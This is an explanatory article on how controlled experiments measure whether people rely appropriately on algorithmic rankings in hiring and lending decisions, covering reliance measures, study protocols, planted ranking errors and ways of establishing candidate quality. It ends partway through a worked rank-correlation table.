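# How experiments test human reliance on algorithmic rankings in high-stakes decisions

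## What it means to rely well on an algorithm's ranking

An algorithmic ranking is an ordering of people or cases that an algorithm produces and shows to a human who then decides. For example, a recruiter might see applicants listed from best match to worst, or a loan officer might see borrowers listed by how likely they are to repay. The human can take the top names, skip some, or look further down the list. Relying well on the ranking, which researchers call appropriate reliance, means following it where it is right and departing from it where it is wrong. The human seldom knows in advance where it is wrong. Researchers test whether people can still rely on it well by running controlled experiments in which they show people a ranking containing errors the researchers know about and record what those people do.

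Most of these experiments concern hiring, where the tools are already common. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) report in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites surveys of personnel professionals in which only 26% of organisations used AI for any personnel work in 2024, and 43% in 2025. Part of the gap probably comes from definitions, since a plain keyword filter is an algorithm, but few managers would call it AI.

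Watching recruiters at work may not show how good a tool is, because recruiters often choose when to use it. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, they can search a database of over 180,000 CVs by hand or look at a list of candidates from a recommender system. According to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), they decide job by job whether to consult the list, often based on how difficult the job looks. If the jobs they fill with the tool turn out worse, the tool may be poor, or the jobs may have been hard. Experimenters avoid this ambiguity by deciding at random who sees the algorithm's output.

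### Rankings, scores and recommendations

Algorithms give decision-makers three kinds of output, and people loosely call all of them "rankings". A score is a number for one case. A recommendation is a suggested decision about one case, such as "interview" or "do not interview". A ranking puts several cases in order.

The hiring company pymetrics turns scores into recommendations. Applicants play online games, and a model converts their play into a score between 0 and 1. Bommasani and colleagues write that a score above 0.5 yields "recommend" and a score below it "do not recommend". Some of the company's clients prefer three or five tiers. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) describes a recruitment firm whose tool produces a ranking instead. The tool matches people in a database against the requirements of a vacancy and gives the recruiter an ordered list, from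 which the recruiter picks candidates to contact.

The same three outputs appear in lending. Suppose a lender's model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying. An estimate of 0.83 on one applicant's file is a score. If the lender's rule is to pass everyone above 0.7, the word "approve" on that file is a recommendation. If the lender has sixty applicants and money for twenty loans, and the loan officer sees all sixty in order of their estimates, that list is a ranking. One product may well supply all three. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance, a collection of worked examples for the EU's AI law, describes a job-matching tool that generates scores, a "top 5 candidates" list and labels such as "high fit".

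Rankings differ from yes/no recommendations in three ways that matter when designing an experiment. A yes/no recommendation is either right or wrong, but a ranking can be partly right. An ordering of ten candidates contains 45 pairs, and the algorithm might order 40 correctly and five incorrectly, so "following the ranking when it is right" needs a more careful definition. A candidate's rank also depends on who else applied, so when a stronger candidate joins the list, everyone below drops a place even though their scores haven't changed. Finally, a ranking without scores doesn't show whether first and second place are almost level or far apart.

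A ranked list also hides uncertainty in the scores. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a prototype that keeps the list, because recruiters are used to it, but lets them reorder it by expected rank, the average position a candidate would take given that uncertainty. Reordering moved a different set of candidates to the top. So even a recruiter who wants to follow the algorithm may have more than one defensible order to choose from.

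Several well-known hiring experiments showed participants recommendations, filtered slates or scores rather than rankings. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 jobs with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of them racially biased. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that people who worked alone or with an unbiased AI chose white and other candidates equally often. Biased recommendations shifted people's choices in the direction of the bias. This is strong evidence that advice sways people, but no one in the study worked through an ordered list. In *What You See Is What You Get?* (2019), participants chose from a filtered slate of candidates whose gender balance the researchers had fixed. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*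 (2022) describes set-ups in which the human accepts or rejects a recommendation. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) describes a field study of web-developer applicants that used scores of up to 100 and varied whether the human assessors could see them.

Some experiments do use actual rankings. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020), 1,079 crowdworkers saw ordered lists of ten candidates and chose their own top four, in order. Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) also studied rankings in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, on the grounds that software for managing job applications now routinely ranks candidates. Findings about recommendations are still useful for thinking about rankings, but how well they carry over needs testing.

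### One party advises, another decides

In what psychologists call a judge-advisor system, an advisor offers an opinion and a judge, who may use or ignore it, makes the decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews research in which the advisor is an AI system and the judge is a human, such as a recruiter given a ranked list or a loan officer given a credit score.

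The judge over-relies on an algorithm by following wrong advice, as when a recruiter invites a weak candidate because the algorithm ranked that person first. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, such as passing over a strong candidate whom the algorithm ranked first. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) trace this distinction to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 treated the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation as opposite failures.

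A well-known psychological explanation for over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. For under-reliance, it is algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm or discount its advice even when the advice is accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues credit the term "algorithm aversion" to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015. People may be averse to an algorithm because they have seen it make mistakes, or because they overrate their own ability. Automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies, whereas over-reliance and under-reliance are things a person does in a particular case, so attributing a case to either tendency takes evidence. For example, a recruiter who rejects a good recommendation may have nothing against algorithms and may have misread the CV.

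One recruiter can also make both errors in a single afternoon, deferring to a wrong ranking for an unfamiliar engineering job and overruling a correct one for a sales job. An average over the afternoon could make the recruiter's reliance look balanced, so researchers count the two errors separately.

Trust is an attitude, a belief or feeling that the system will help, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, and researchers measure it by what people choose. Either can occur without the other. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them, while someone else may have to rely on a system they trust little. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people also rely on machines to save time and reduce their workload. In hiring, for example, the positions in the pymetrics data drew an average of 2,404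 applications each, more than any hiring manager can read, whatever they think of the software. A study that reports only that participants "trusted the ranking" therefore doesn't show whether they followed it or whether they should have.

### Why agreement says little about judgement

The easiest measure to record in an experiment is how often the human's choice matches the algorithm's, but it is a poor guide to how well the human judges. Imagine an algorithm that makes 100 yes/no recommendations, 80 of them right, and four recruiters who use it differently.

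| What the recruiter does | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 100 | 80 |
| Departs from the 20 that are wrong | 80 | 100 |
| Departs from 20 picked by chance | 80 | 68 on average |
| Departs from 20 that are right | 80 | 60 |

Three of the four recruiters agree with the algorithm at exactly the same rate, but their results range from perfect to worse than the algorithm alone. The recruiter who always follows the algorithm beats two of those three without exercising any judgement. That approach works well only when the algorithm is right. It is not appropriate reliance under the definition Raees and Papangelis adopt, which requires telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference.

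Departing from an algorithm's ranking is not good in itself. Bommasani and colleagues mention earlier work in which applicants whom the algorithm ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time. Recruiters therefore did not just take the top of the list, but the figure doesn't show whether the list or the recruiters were right. There is some reason to doubt recruiters' judgment. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cites a study by Hoffman and colleagues of 15 service-sector firms, in which hires were worse on average where managers appeared to make exceptions more often. This is a correlation, and some of the exceptions may still have been wise.

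Agreement also doesn't show whether the algorithm influenced the choice. A recruiter may choose the candidate the algorithm ranked first because of the ranking, or because that candidate was plainly the best and the recruiter would have chosen them anyway. To separate the two, the researcher has to know what people choose without the advice. Ranked lists complicate this further because people tend to pick from the top of a list regardless of who or what ordered it.

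Many studies still measure only whether people agree with the algorithm. Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for studies of appropriate reliance and got 729 results. Only 22 met their criteria, which required an experiment with human participants and an objective measure of whether reliance was appropriate. Several of the excluded studies had measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI, or how often people switched to its answer.

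### High stakes and the duty of oversight

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake can seriously harm someone's livelihood, liberty, health or rights, usually someone other than the person deciding. The European Union's AI Act uses a similar test, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring for loans among the uses that can meet it. In hiring, the harm can also accumulate because many employers buy from the same few vendors. In the pymetrics data, 4% of the applicants who applied for ten positions got "do not recommend" for all ten, more than chance would produce. Online experiments can copy the form of such decisions but not their stakes, because no one loses a job when a participant makes a mistake.

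Under the Act, a recruiter's ability to override a hiring tool does not by itself exempt the tool from the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires suppliers of such tools to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The Commission's *Article 26* text requires employers who use the tools to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

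These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for hiring systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, lists late technical standards among the reasons. Tools already on the market by then will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

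Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override a bad output, but it does not specify how many bad outputs they must catch. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of effective oversight, each harder than the last. At the lowest level, the human takes over when the system fails. At the second, the human detects the system's errors and decides whether to overrule it. The highest level requires appropriate reliance, up to the point where human and machine together do better than either alone. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. A recruiter who can override a ranking but cannot spot a misplaced candidate is in roughly that position, and only a test with known errors would reveal it.

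### The parts of an experiment

A factor is a feature that the researcher varies, such as whether the algorithm gives reasons. A condition is one combination of these features. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends, among others, a condition with a human working alone, one with an AI prediction and no rationale, and one with a prediction and a rationale that points to the evidence. A factor is between-participants if each person sees only one version of it, and within-participants if each person sees several. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, the ranking algorithm was a between-participants factor because each participant saw only one of the three algorithms, and the job was a within-participants factor because each participant chose candidates for all three jobs. Ground truth is the standard of correctness against which the researcher scores both the algorithm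 and the participant. The researcher needs it to tell which departures from a ranking were mistakes.

To build the experiment, a researcher first chooses the decision task and the errors the algorithm will make. The researcher then needs candidates of known quality and a plan for distributing treatments across participants. The next step is to measure reliance, which is harder for a whole ranking than for a single recommendation, and to distinguish it from the habit of reading the top of the list. The researcher can then add explanations as a further treatment, and must decide how the materials will signal gender, ethnicity and other legally protected characteristics. Finally, the researcher recruits participants and checks whether people who make these decisions for a living behave the same way.

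## Building the decision task and the algorithm's mistakes

A researcher testing reliance on a ranking has to decide what participants do with it, when they see it, and what mistakes it contains. A planted mistake is informative only if participants could notice it and correct it in their response.

### What the participant does

Picking one candidate is the simplest task. Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, had 122 people, most of them students, act as hiring managers for a telecommunications company. In each of five rounds, participants heard six applicants introduce themselves in recordings of about a minute and chose one to hire. Some participants also saw a ranking that sorted the applicants into A, B and C groups of two. A pick is easy to score (one point for an A applicant, half a point for a B, nothing for a C) and resembles a real hiring decision.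 But it shows little about how participants judged the other five applicants. Someone who hires the top-ranked applicant may agree with the entire ranking or may never have looked below first place, and a ranking mistake near the bottom of the list will rarely show up in the data.

A shortlist reveals more, because researchers can see whether a participant left out an overrated applicant, included an underrated one, or both. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, again mostly students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs and put the five in order. The crowdworkers in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* likewise chose an ordered top four. A shortlist doesn't show how participants would rank the candidates they left out. And when it must contain five names, a participant who likes only three candidates has to add two more, and may simply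 take them from the top of the algorithm's ranking.

Re-ranking the whole list avoids both problems because it records an opinion on every pair of candidates. But it takes longer, and few people care whether someone comes seventh or eighth, so much of the movement near the bottom may be noise. If the list starts in the algorithm's order, leaving a candidate in place takes no effort, so the researcher can't distinguish agreement from fatigue.

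Rating each case shows how far apart a participant thinks two candidates are, which a ranking does not. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, 260 German-speaking adults saw eight applicants for each of two jobs. Each applicant had a slider set to the algorithm's score, which participants could change. An untouched slider is ambiguous, as is a candidate left in place in a ranking task. The researchers had fixed the two finalists in advance, so participants' corrections never affected who won. The sliders therefore show which scores participants disagreed with, but not whom they would have hired.

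Researchers can also get more detail from a yes/no decision by asking how confident people are in it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had recruiters decide whether to interview each candidate and then state their confidence on a five-point scale. Together, the two answers form a ten-point scale from a very confident no to a very confident yes. The recruiters could accept as many candidates as they liked, so candidates weren't competing with each other and the experiment tested recommendations rather than rankings.

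### When the ranking appears

In a before-and-after protocol, the participant decides alone, sees the algorithm's output and may then revise. The first decision is a baseline that shows what that person chose on that case without the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. The participant reads a person's profile, makes a yes/no prediction and rates their confidence from 1 to 7. The AI's prediction then appears with an explanation, and the participant has to select the features the explanation highlighted to prove they read it. Finally, they make a second prediction and rate their confidence again.

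In a single-stage protocol, participants see the algorithm's output from the start and decide once. Because they give no initial answer, researchers can't count how many change their minds. This is probably why 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a before-and-after protocol and only four used a single-stage one, with some using both.

Asking participants for their own answer first provides a baseline, but it may also make them less willing to change that answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two protocols with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output alongside the X-ray (the single-stage group), and eight recorded their own diagnosis before seeing it (the before-and-after group). When the AI flagged a finding, the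 single-stage group reported it 71% of the time and the before-and-after group 65%. The before-and-after group changed only 70 of its 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that initially disagreed with the AI, even though the AI alone was more accurate than the group.

On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, the single-stage group, which agreed with the AI more often, was more accurate than the other group when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). The differences and the groups were small, but this is the pattern one would expect if people rely more on advice when they see it first, whether or not it is right.

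Other comparisons have had different results. Fogliato and colleagues cite three earlier experiments with lay participants. Deciding alone first marginally improved accuracy in one, made no difference in another, and reduced reliance on wrong advice in the third. *Thinking Twice* (2026), a study of generative AI use with 130 participants, found that people who tried a problem alone before consulting the AI did better than both those who had it from the start and those who never had it. They also improved on their own first answers, so people don't always stick to an early decision.

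It seems clear that the before-and-after protocol can affect the reliance it is used to measure. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) lists it among "cognitive forcing" designs, which aim to make people think before they accept advice. Other designs on the list show the advice only on request or after a 30-second wait. A researcher who uses the protocol to measure over-reliance is therefore also using a known method of reducing it, and may underestimate how much would occur in an office where recruiters see the ranking first.

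The order in which people see a list and search for themselves matters in real workplaces too. Recruiters at Jobindex who used the recommended list often searched for more candidates by hand afterwards. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* reports that these later searches produced fairer results for gender than manual searches without the list. The comparison isn't randomised, but it suggests that seeing a list may change how people search afterwards. Asking them to ignore the list and say what they would have done therefore can't replace a baseline from people who haven't seen it.

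### Why some participants should revise without advice

People also change their minds simply because they get a second chance. Suppose 100 participants first pick the wrong candidate, then see a ranking, and 30 switch to the right one. In a control group, another 100 who first picked wrong get the same pause and invitation to revise, but no ranking, and 12 switch. The ranking then accounts for only 18 of the 30 switches.

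Yes/no answers make it easier to mistake an unrelated change of mind for reliance on the algorithm. Anyone who disagrees with the algorithm and then changes their answer ends up agreeing with it, even if they never read the advice and just noticed something in the CV.

Langer and colleagues' experiment lacked this control. One group saw the ranking only after making a first choice and could then revise it, while the group with no ranking decided once. The group that could revise was more satisfied with its decisions, and its confidence in selecting personnel grew faster. Either the ranking or the chance to reconsider may have caused these differences.

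A single-stage experiment needs a different control group, which decides once and never sees a ranking. If the researcher assigns people at random, the difference between the groups shows how far the ranking shifted choices on average, but not which individuals it shifted. A study with four groups can run both protocols, each with its own control, and check whether they lead to the same conclusion.

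### A working model or a simulated one

The ranking can come from a working model, or the researcher can write it by hand and present it as an algorithm's. Raees and Papangelis counted 15 experiments with working models and seven with simulated ones. They warn that people may treat a simulated system differently from a real one.

Using a working model gives an experiment realistic machine errors. Fogliato and colleagues used a set of neural networks that the radiologists' employer was considering deploying. But researchers can't choose which errors a working model makes, and a good model makes few. The AI in this study was right on 94% of findings. To make the task harder, the researchers favoured X-rays on which earlier experts had disagreed, but this also made the correct answers less certain.

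With a simulated algorithm, the researcher can show the same candidates in a sound ranking that matches their established quality and in a flawed ranking that contains known errors. Nothing else differs, so any difference in choices comes from the errors. However, the errors may be too crude or too tidy to resemble those of a commercial product.

One compromise is to use a real model's mistakes but control how many appear in the task. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) trained two models and drew 30 correct and 30 incorrect predictions from each. The drawback was that participants saw advice that was right only half the time, from models that had scored 82% and 73% in testing.

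### Planting the errors

The researcher can swap two candidates, move a strong one far down the ranking or demote a group, and these errors distort the ranking by different amounts. In a sound ranking of ten people, swapping second and third place reverses one of the 45 pairs. Swapping second and ninth reverses 13, because the two candidates are now in the wrong order relative to each other and to each of the six people between them. In general, swapping two candidates *d* places apart reverses 2*d* − 1 pairs. Moving the second candidate to ninth place, and everyone from third to ninth up one, reverses only *d* pairs, which here is seven.

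Swapping two candidates in the ranking creates two errors, since one is now overrated and the other underrated. Participants may well notice the overrated candidate near the top but never reach the underrated one. Moving just a strong candidate far down the list tests more specifically whether people look that far.

Researchers can simulate a discriminatory algorithm by lowering one group's scores. *Michael is better than Mehmet* used a simulated algorithm that scored two of the eight applicants 10% lower than equally qualified Germans. Those two had names and photographs that suggested a Turkish background. Participants made somewhat larger corrections overall when the scores were biased. For the manager's job, they raised the two Turkish applicants' scores by an average of 4.7 and 0.7 points, well short of undoing the penalty, though they also lowered several German applicants' scores more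 than participants in the unbiased condition did. In a ranking, the effect of such a penalty depends on how close together the scores are. Taking ten points off a score of 80 drops an applicant three places if the next candidates have 79, 78 and 77, but no places if the next has 65.

Participants must also be able to find the errors. In *Check the box!*, the researchers planted three errors among the ten applicants for each job. Two applicants had high ratings but lacked an essential requirement, and a third had a low rating because the system had failed to recognise the academic title "Magister". The opening screen showed only the ratings and a few keywords, so participants had to open the applicants' profiles to find any of the errors. The software recorded their clicks and the time they spent, so the researchers could distinguish participants who never opened the profiles from those who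 did and still chose badly.

Participants can also correct an algorithm when they have information it lacks. McLaughlin and Spiess (2023), in *An Online Experiment on Compliance to Recommendation Algorithms in a Hiring Task*, registered a plan for a game based on this idea. Players know which job an applicant wants and the odds that applicants for that job are good, while the algorithm uses only the applicant's personality type. Every engineering applicant is good, so a sensible player ignores the advice and hires them all. For the other two jobs, the odds are 60% and 40%, and the advice may help.

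Researchers have to compromise on how many errors to plant. If a participant sees 20 recommendations and four are wrong, and would have got one of those four wrong anyway, only three cases remain in which bad advice could have caused a mistake. Planting more errors gives more data, but participants may conclude that the algorithm is useless and stop consulting it. A study with no errors cannot measure over-reliance at all. Langer and colleagues' ranking was always correct, so following it could never count as over-reliance. Their task was also so easy that by the fourth round nearly everyone chose an A applicant, with or without the ranking.

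The size of the errors matters as much as their number. Participants can reasonably leave the order alone if the researcher has swapped two nearly equal candidates. But if the top-ranked candidate for an accounting job has no accounting qualification, almost everyone who opens the CV will notice, so the experiment mostly tests whether participants open it.

### What participants know about accuracy

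Whether it is reasonable to follow a ranking depends partly on what people believe about it. Langer and colleagues gave no information about reliability, so participants had only their own expectations and what they learned during the task. Kupfer and colleagues warned one group that similar systems had made errors and that checking was essential, but didn't say how often the errors occurred. Dell'Acqua gave recruiters an accurate percentage for the algorithm's reliability and then let them try it out.

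Some researchers deliberately mislead participants about an algorithm's accuracy. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), participants read that a model was 85% accurate and practised on cases chosen to match that figure, but in the main test its advice was right only 58.3% of the time. The researchers wanted people to anchor on the AI so that they could test whether more time would reduce this anchoring. As a general measure of over-reliance, the design is unfair to participants, because it isn't careless to follow an adviser they have good reason to think is 85% accurate, even when the advice turns out to be wrong.

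### Dell'Acqua's recruiters

Dell'Acqua's working paper, from the early 2020s, is the best-known attempt to vary an algorithm's quality in hiring. Dell'Acqua tested whether a better algorithm might lead to worse decisions because people stop paying attention. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each for a software job, judging only mathematical ability. They received their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The CVs described real people who had taken an international skills test, so the right answers were known.

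Each recruiter judged four CVs alone, then eight with the assigned algorithm, learning after every decision whether it was correct. The main results come from the remaining 32 CVs, which recruiters judged without feedback. One group received perfect predictions, another had a "good" AI that was right about 85% of the time, a third had a "bad" AI that was right about 75% of the time, and a fourth had no AI. The two imperfect algorithms were working models that software engineers had built for an earlier experiment. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, leaving 162.

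| Algorithm | Advice followed | Correct yes/no decisions, compared with no AI | Ten-point accuracy, compared with no AI | Seconds per CV, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 85% | +12.5 percentage points | +0.76 | −1.4 |
| Good | 74% | +2.1 percentage points | +0.08 | −1.4 |
| Bad | 53% | +3.1 percentage points | +0.29 | +10.0 |

*Estimates adjusted for recruiters' characteristics. Without AI, recruiters made 72.3% of decisions correctly, scored 7.08 on the ten-point scale and spent 20.2 seconds per CV.*

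Recruiters with the bad AI spent about 50% more time on each CV than those without AI, and they were slightly more accurate than recruiters with the good AI. Dell'Acqua concludes that people with the good AI were "falling asleep at the wheel". The evidence on time is strong, but the evidence on accuracy is weaker, because the gap between the good and bad AI is borderline significant on the ten-point scale and indistinguishable from chance on the yes/no decisions. The number of clicks, the other measure of effort, didn't clearly differ either.

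In their yes/no decisions, recruiters with the good AI were right on about 74% of CVs, but they would have been right on about 85% had they followed every recommendation. Many of their mistakes must therefore have come from rejecting correct recommendations. Inattention may explain some of the mistakes, but blind obedience can't explain them all. The more experienced recruiters gained most from the bad AI, and did worse than their less experienced colleagues with the perfect AI because they overrode it more.

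Later work suggests that employers can keep people alert without buying a worse algorithm. Participants whom Kupfer and colleagues warned about errors checked more of the applicants' information, and participants who checked more chose more suitable applicants. The link between checking and choosing is a correlation, so careful people may just be better at both. Reminding participants that they were legally responsible for the decision did not increase checking.

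People don't reliably become more vigilant when an algorithm is worse. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that in Wilson and colleagues' experiment with racially biased recommendations, people chose the candidates the AI favoured up to 90% of the time. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were told how accurate their algorithm was and had eight rounds of feedback to alert them to its mistakes. People who have to discover an algorithm's faults without such help may be much less vigilant.

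### The mix of errors

Dell'Acqua's two imperfect algorithms differed in how often they erred and in what recruiters were told about them, and they may also have erred on different kinds of candidates. Von Felten and colleagues held the error rate constant and varied the pattern of errors. Their 46 British participants, none recruited for medical expertise, had to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other was trained on data with class imbalance, meaning that one outcome dominated. About 90% of its cases were dengue, and it diagnosed dengue far too often.

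Each participant used both models, in random order, for 60 cases each, answering before and after seeing the advice. Both models were right 30 times and wrong 30 times, but the unbalanced model's lopsided errors made people better at resisting bad advice and much worse at accepting good advice. When participants were first wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time with the balanced model and 12% with the unbalanced one (a standard reliance measure called RAIR). When they were first right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 58% of the time with the balanced model and 75% with the unbalanced one (another standard measure, RSR).

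The researchers think participants noticed the lean towards dengue and stopped following the algorithm's advice. Another possibility is that participants relied on the instructions, which had described dengue as very rare in Europe, although the unbalanced set contained a surplus of it. Those who did had good reason to reject a dengue diagnosis, even when it was correct.

The experiment also looked at base-rate neglect, the tendency to overlook how common something is when judging a single case. Before any advice, participants correctly chose dengue less often than a cold, but they chose influenza about as often as a cold, although colds are much more common. The unbalanced model worsened this neglect. After its advice, the odds of answering dengue rather than a cold were about twice those with the balanced model. Over the trials, participants using it also became more likely to answer dengue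 before seeing its advice. So even people who rejected most of the model's corrections seem to have picked up some of its bias.

That drift is a problem for the before-and-after protocol, because by the fiftieth case the algorithm has already influenced the participant's first answer. A control group that never sees the algorithm would show how much first answers change through practice alone.

The same design would work for a ranking, although this experiment didn't include one. Researchers could build two flawed rankings of ten candidates, each misplacing three candidates by the same number of places. The three would have nothing in common in one ranking, while in the other they would all be returning from a career break. Participants might notice the career-break pattern and correct for it, or they might stop trusting the whole ranking, including the seven candidates it had placed correctly.

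## Preparing candidates whose quality is known

A researcher can plant an error in a ranking only after establishing the correct order. Suppose a recruiter prefers the candidate in fourth place to the one in second. If nobody knows which of the two is better, the researcher can't tell whether the recruiter has corrected a mistake or made one. Past hiring decisions can't settle the question, because they show only whom earlier recruiters preferred. Dell'Acqua regards this as a difficulty for studies of AI in general, since the right answer is often unknown.

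Researchers establish which candidates are better in one of three ways. They invent candidates who meet a set number of job requirements, ask independent judges to rate candidates, or measure how well people later perform. "Better" means something slightly different in each case.

### Where the standard comes from

Inventing the candidates is the simplest method, because the researcher knows their order before anyone reads a CV. Fabris and colleagues give the example of a job that asks for a master's degree, five years of experience and five skills. A strong candidate might have the degree, four years and four of the skills, and a weak one a bachelor's degree, two years and three skills. The strong candidate is ahead on all three requirements, so the order is the same however an employer weighs them. If the weak candidate had seven years of experience, the order would depend on how much experience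 counts relative to the other requirements, and reasonable employers would disagree about that. The safest design makes the better candidate at least equal on every requirement. Even then, the grade measures only how well a CV matches an advertisement, which may not be how well the person would do the job.

Independent judges can also grade real CVs. For *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025), eight freelance recruiters chose the better match for a search from pairs of LinkedIn profiles. The researchers then treated the four recruiters who most often agreed with the majority as their high-quality judges. This makes the standard look more consistent than it is, because it leaves out the recruiters who disagreed more often.

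Measured performance comes closest to what an employer wants to know. Dell'Acqua used applicants' mathematics test results, which were a fair standard only because recruiters were judging only mathematical ability. Otherwise, a recruiter who rejected a good mathematician for having no programming experience could have been marked wrong for a decision that was right for the job. Such data are rare in ordinary workplaces because employers never see how the applicants they rejected would have performed (the "selective labels" problem).

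### Scoring decisions against later performance

*Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022; later published in *Management Science*) measured the quality of every applicant by having them all do the job. In the online experiment, 744 "workers" spent two minutes on each of three tasks: solving visual reasoning puzzles, counting zeros in grids, and a "job task" that mixed the two. Another 754 people acted as managers. Each manager studied the full results of 20 workers to learn how the first two tasks related to the job task, then chose one worker from each of 20 pairs, seeing only their gender and their scores on the first two tasks. Managers earned £2 if, in one randomly selected pair, they had chosen the worker who did better on the job task.

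Managers picked the better performer in 55.9% of pairs, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. An algorithm that used the same information was right in 66.9%. Managers decided only whether to hand all their hiring decisions over to the algorithm, without seeing its choices for particular pairs, so the experiment did not test reliance on a ranking. The share who handed over their decisions was 34%, and it was 50% among managers who first learned how many of their own choices had been correct. The researchers could give that feedback only because they knew which candidate in each pair had performed better. Knowing this also allowed them to find a fault in the algorithm. Women made up 85% of its hires but only 63% of the better performers in these pairs.

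Later performance is an unreliable way to judge a single decision. In this experiment, gender and the first two scores explained only about 44% of the variation in job-task scores, so a manager could weigh the evidence perfectly and still often pick the worker who went on to do worse. Such bad luck averages out over hundreds of decisions, but it may not in a ranking of six people.

Qiu and Wang (2025), in *The Impact of AI-assistance on Recruitment Judgment*, describe a registered plan to apply the same idea to a real job. They would advertise research assistant posts across the University of Michigan and ask 200 recruiters and 50 PhD students to review six applicants each. Reviewers would rate their willingness to hire each applicant from 1 to 10, and their reward would depend on how the resulting order compared with the applicants' order in a small replication task during the internship.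 The trial is about AI-written cover letters, so reviewers would see no algorithmic ranking, but researchers could score responses to such a ranking in the same way. The registry entry, last updated in July 2025, lists the trial as in development.

Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler have since studied a real workplace. In *Improving AI Hiring*, they trained an algorithm to predict the productivity of microfinance loan officers, to see whether behavioural measures taken from applicants would make its predictions more accurate.

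### Grading CVs step by step

A researcher who can't put applicants to work has to grade their CVs instead. A careful procedure combines invented profiles with independent judges.

1. Write the job requirements, and make them specific enough to check. "Three years of payroll experience" works better than "a strong background in finance". Fabris and colleagues compiled theirs from job portals such as LinkedIn and InfoJobs.
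2. Write profiles at several levels, and more of them than the experiment needs. For each skilled job, Fabris and colleagues wrote eight strong profiles, four medium and eight weak. They kept differences in experience within three years so that judges wouldn't be reacting to age.
3. Remove names and employers before anyone rates the profiles, because judges may react to a foreign name or a famous firm. This has a cost, since employers and universities are also evidence of quality. Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, describe a tool for sorting academic job applications that removes names but keeps institutions for this reason. If the researcher puts a prestigious employer back into the CV afterwards, the grade may no longer hold.
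4. Have judges rate every profile without seeing the intended grades. Fabris and colleagues' judges rated education, experience and skills separately and then gave an overall score from 1 (meets none of the requirements) to 5 (exceeds them). Each profile's score was the average of three judges. With so few, one judge's change of mind by a single point moves the average by a third of a point, which can reorder close candidates.
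5. Check how far the judges agree with each other and with the intended grades.
6. Discard or rewrite ambiguous profiles. Some will split the judges. Others will get a consistent rating that contradicts the design, as happened when Fabris and colleagues' judges gave lower ratings to recent migrants' profiles, which used unusual job terms.
7. Pilot the task with people who see no ranking and who won't take part in the main experiment. If they can't tell a strong candidate from a weak one, it isn't careless to follow a ranking that swaps the two. A pilot can also reveal unintended cues. For example, Wilson and colleagues found that people were judging quality by employment dates, and removed the dates.

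### Measuring agreement between judges

Judges differ in strictness, so one judge's 6 may be another's 8. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) found large differences of this kind among experts scoring business ideas, and warns against pooling raw scores. For a ranking experiment, strictness matters less than whether judges put candidates in the same order.

Spearman's rank correlation measures exactly that. The researcher converts each judge's scores into ranks, takes the difference *d* between the two ranks each candidate received, and calculates

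ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of candidates and Σ*d*² is the sum of the squared differences. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The formula assumes no ties. Here is an example with five candidates.

| Candidate | Judge 1's score (rank) | Judge 2's score (rank) | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
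| P | 9 (1) | 6 (2) | 1 |
| Q | 8 (2) | 7 (1) | 1 |
| R | 6 (3) | 4 (3) | 0 |
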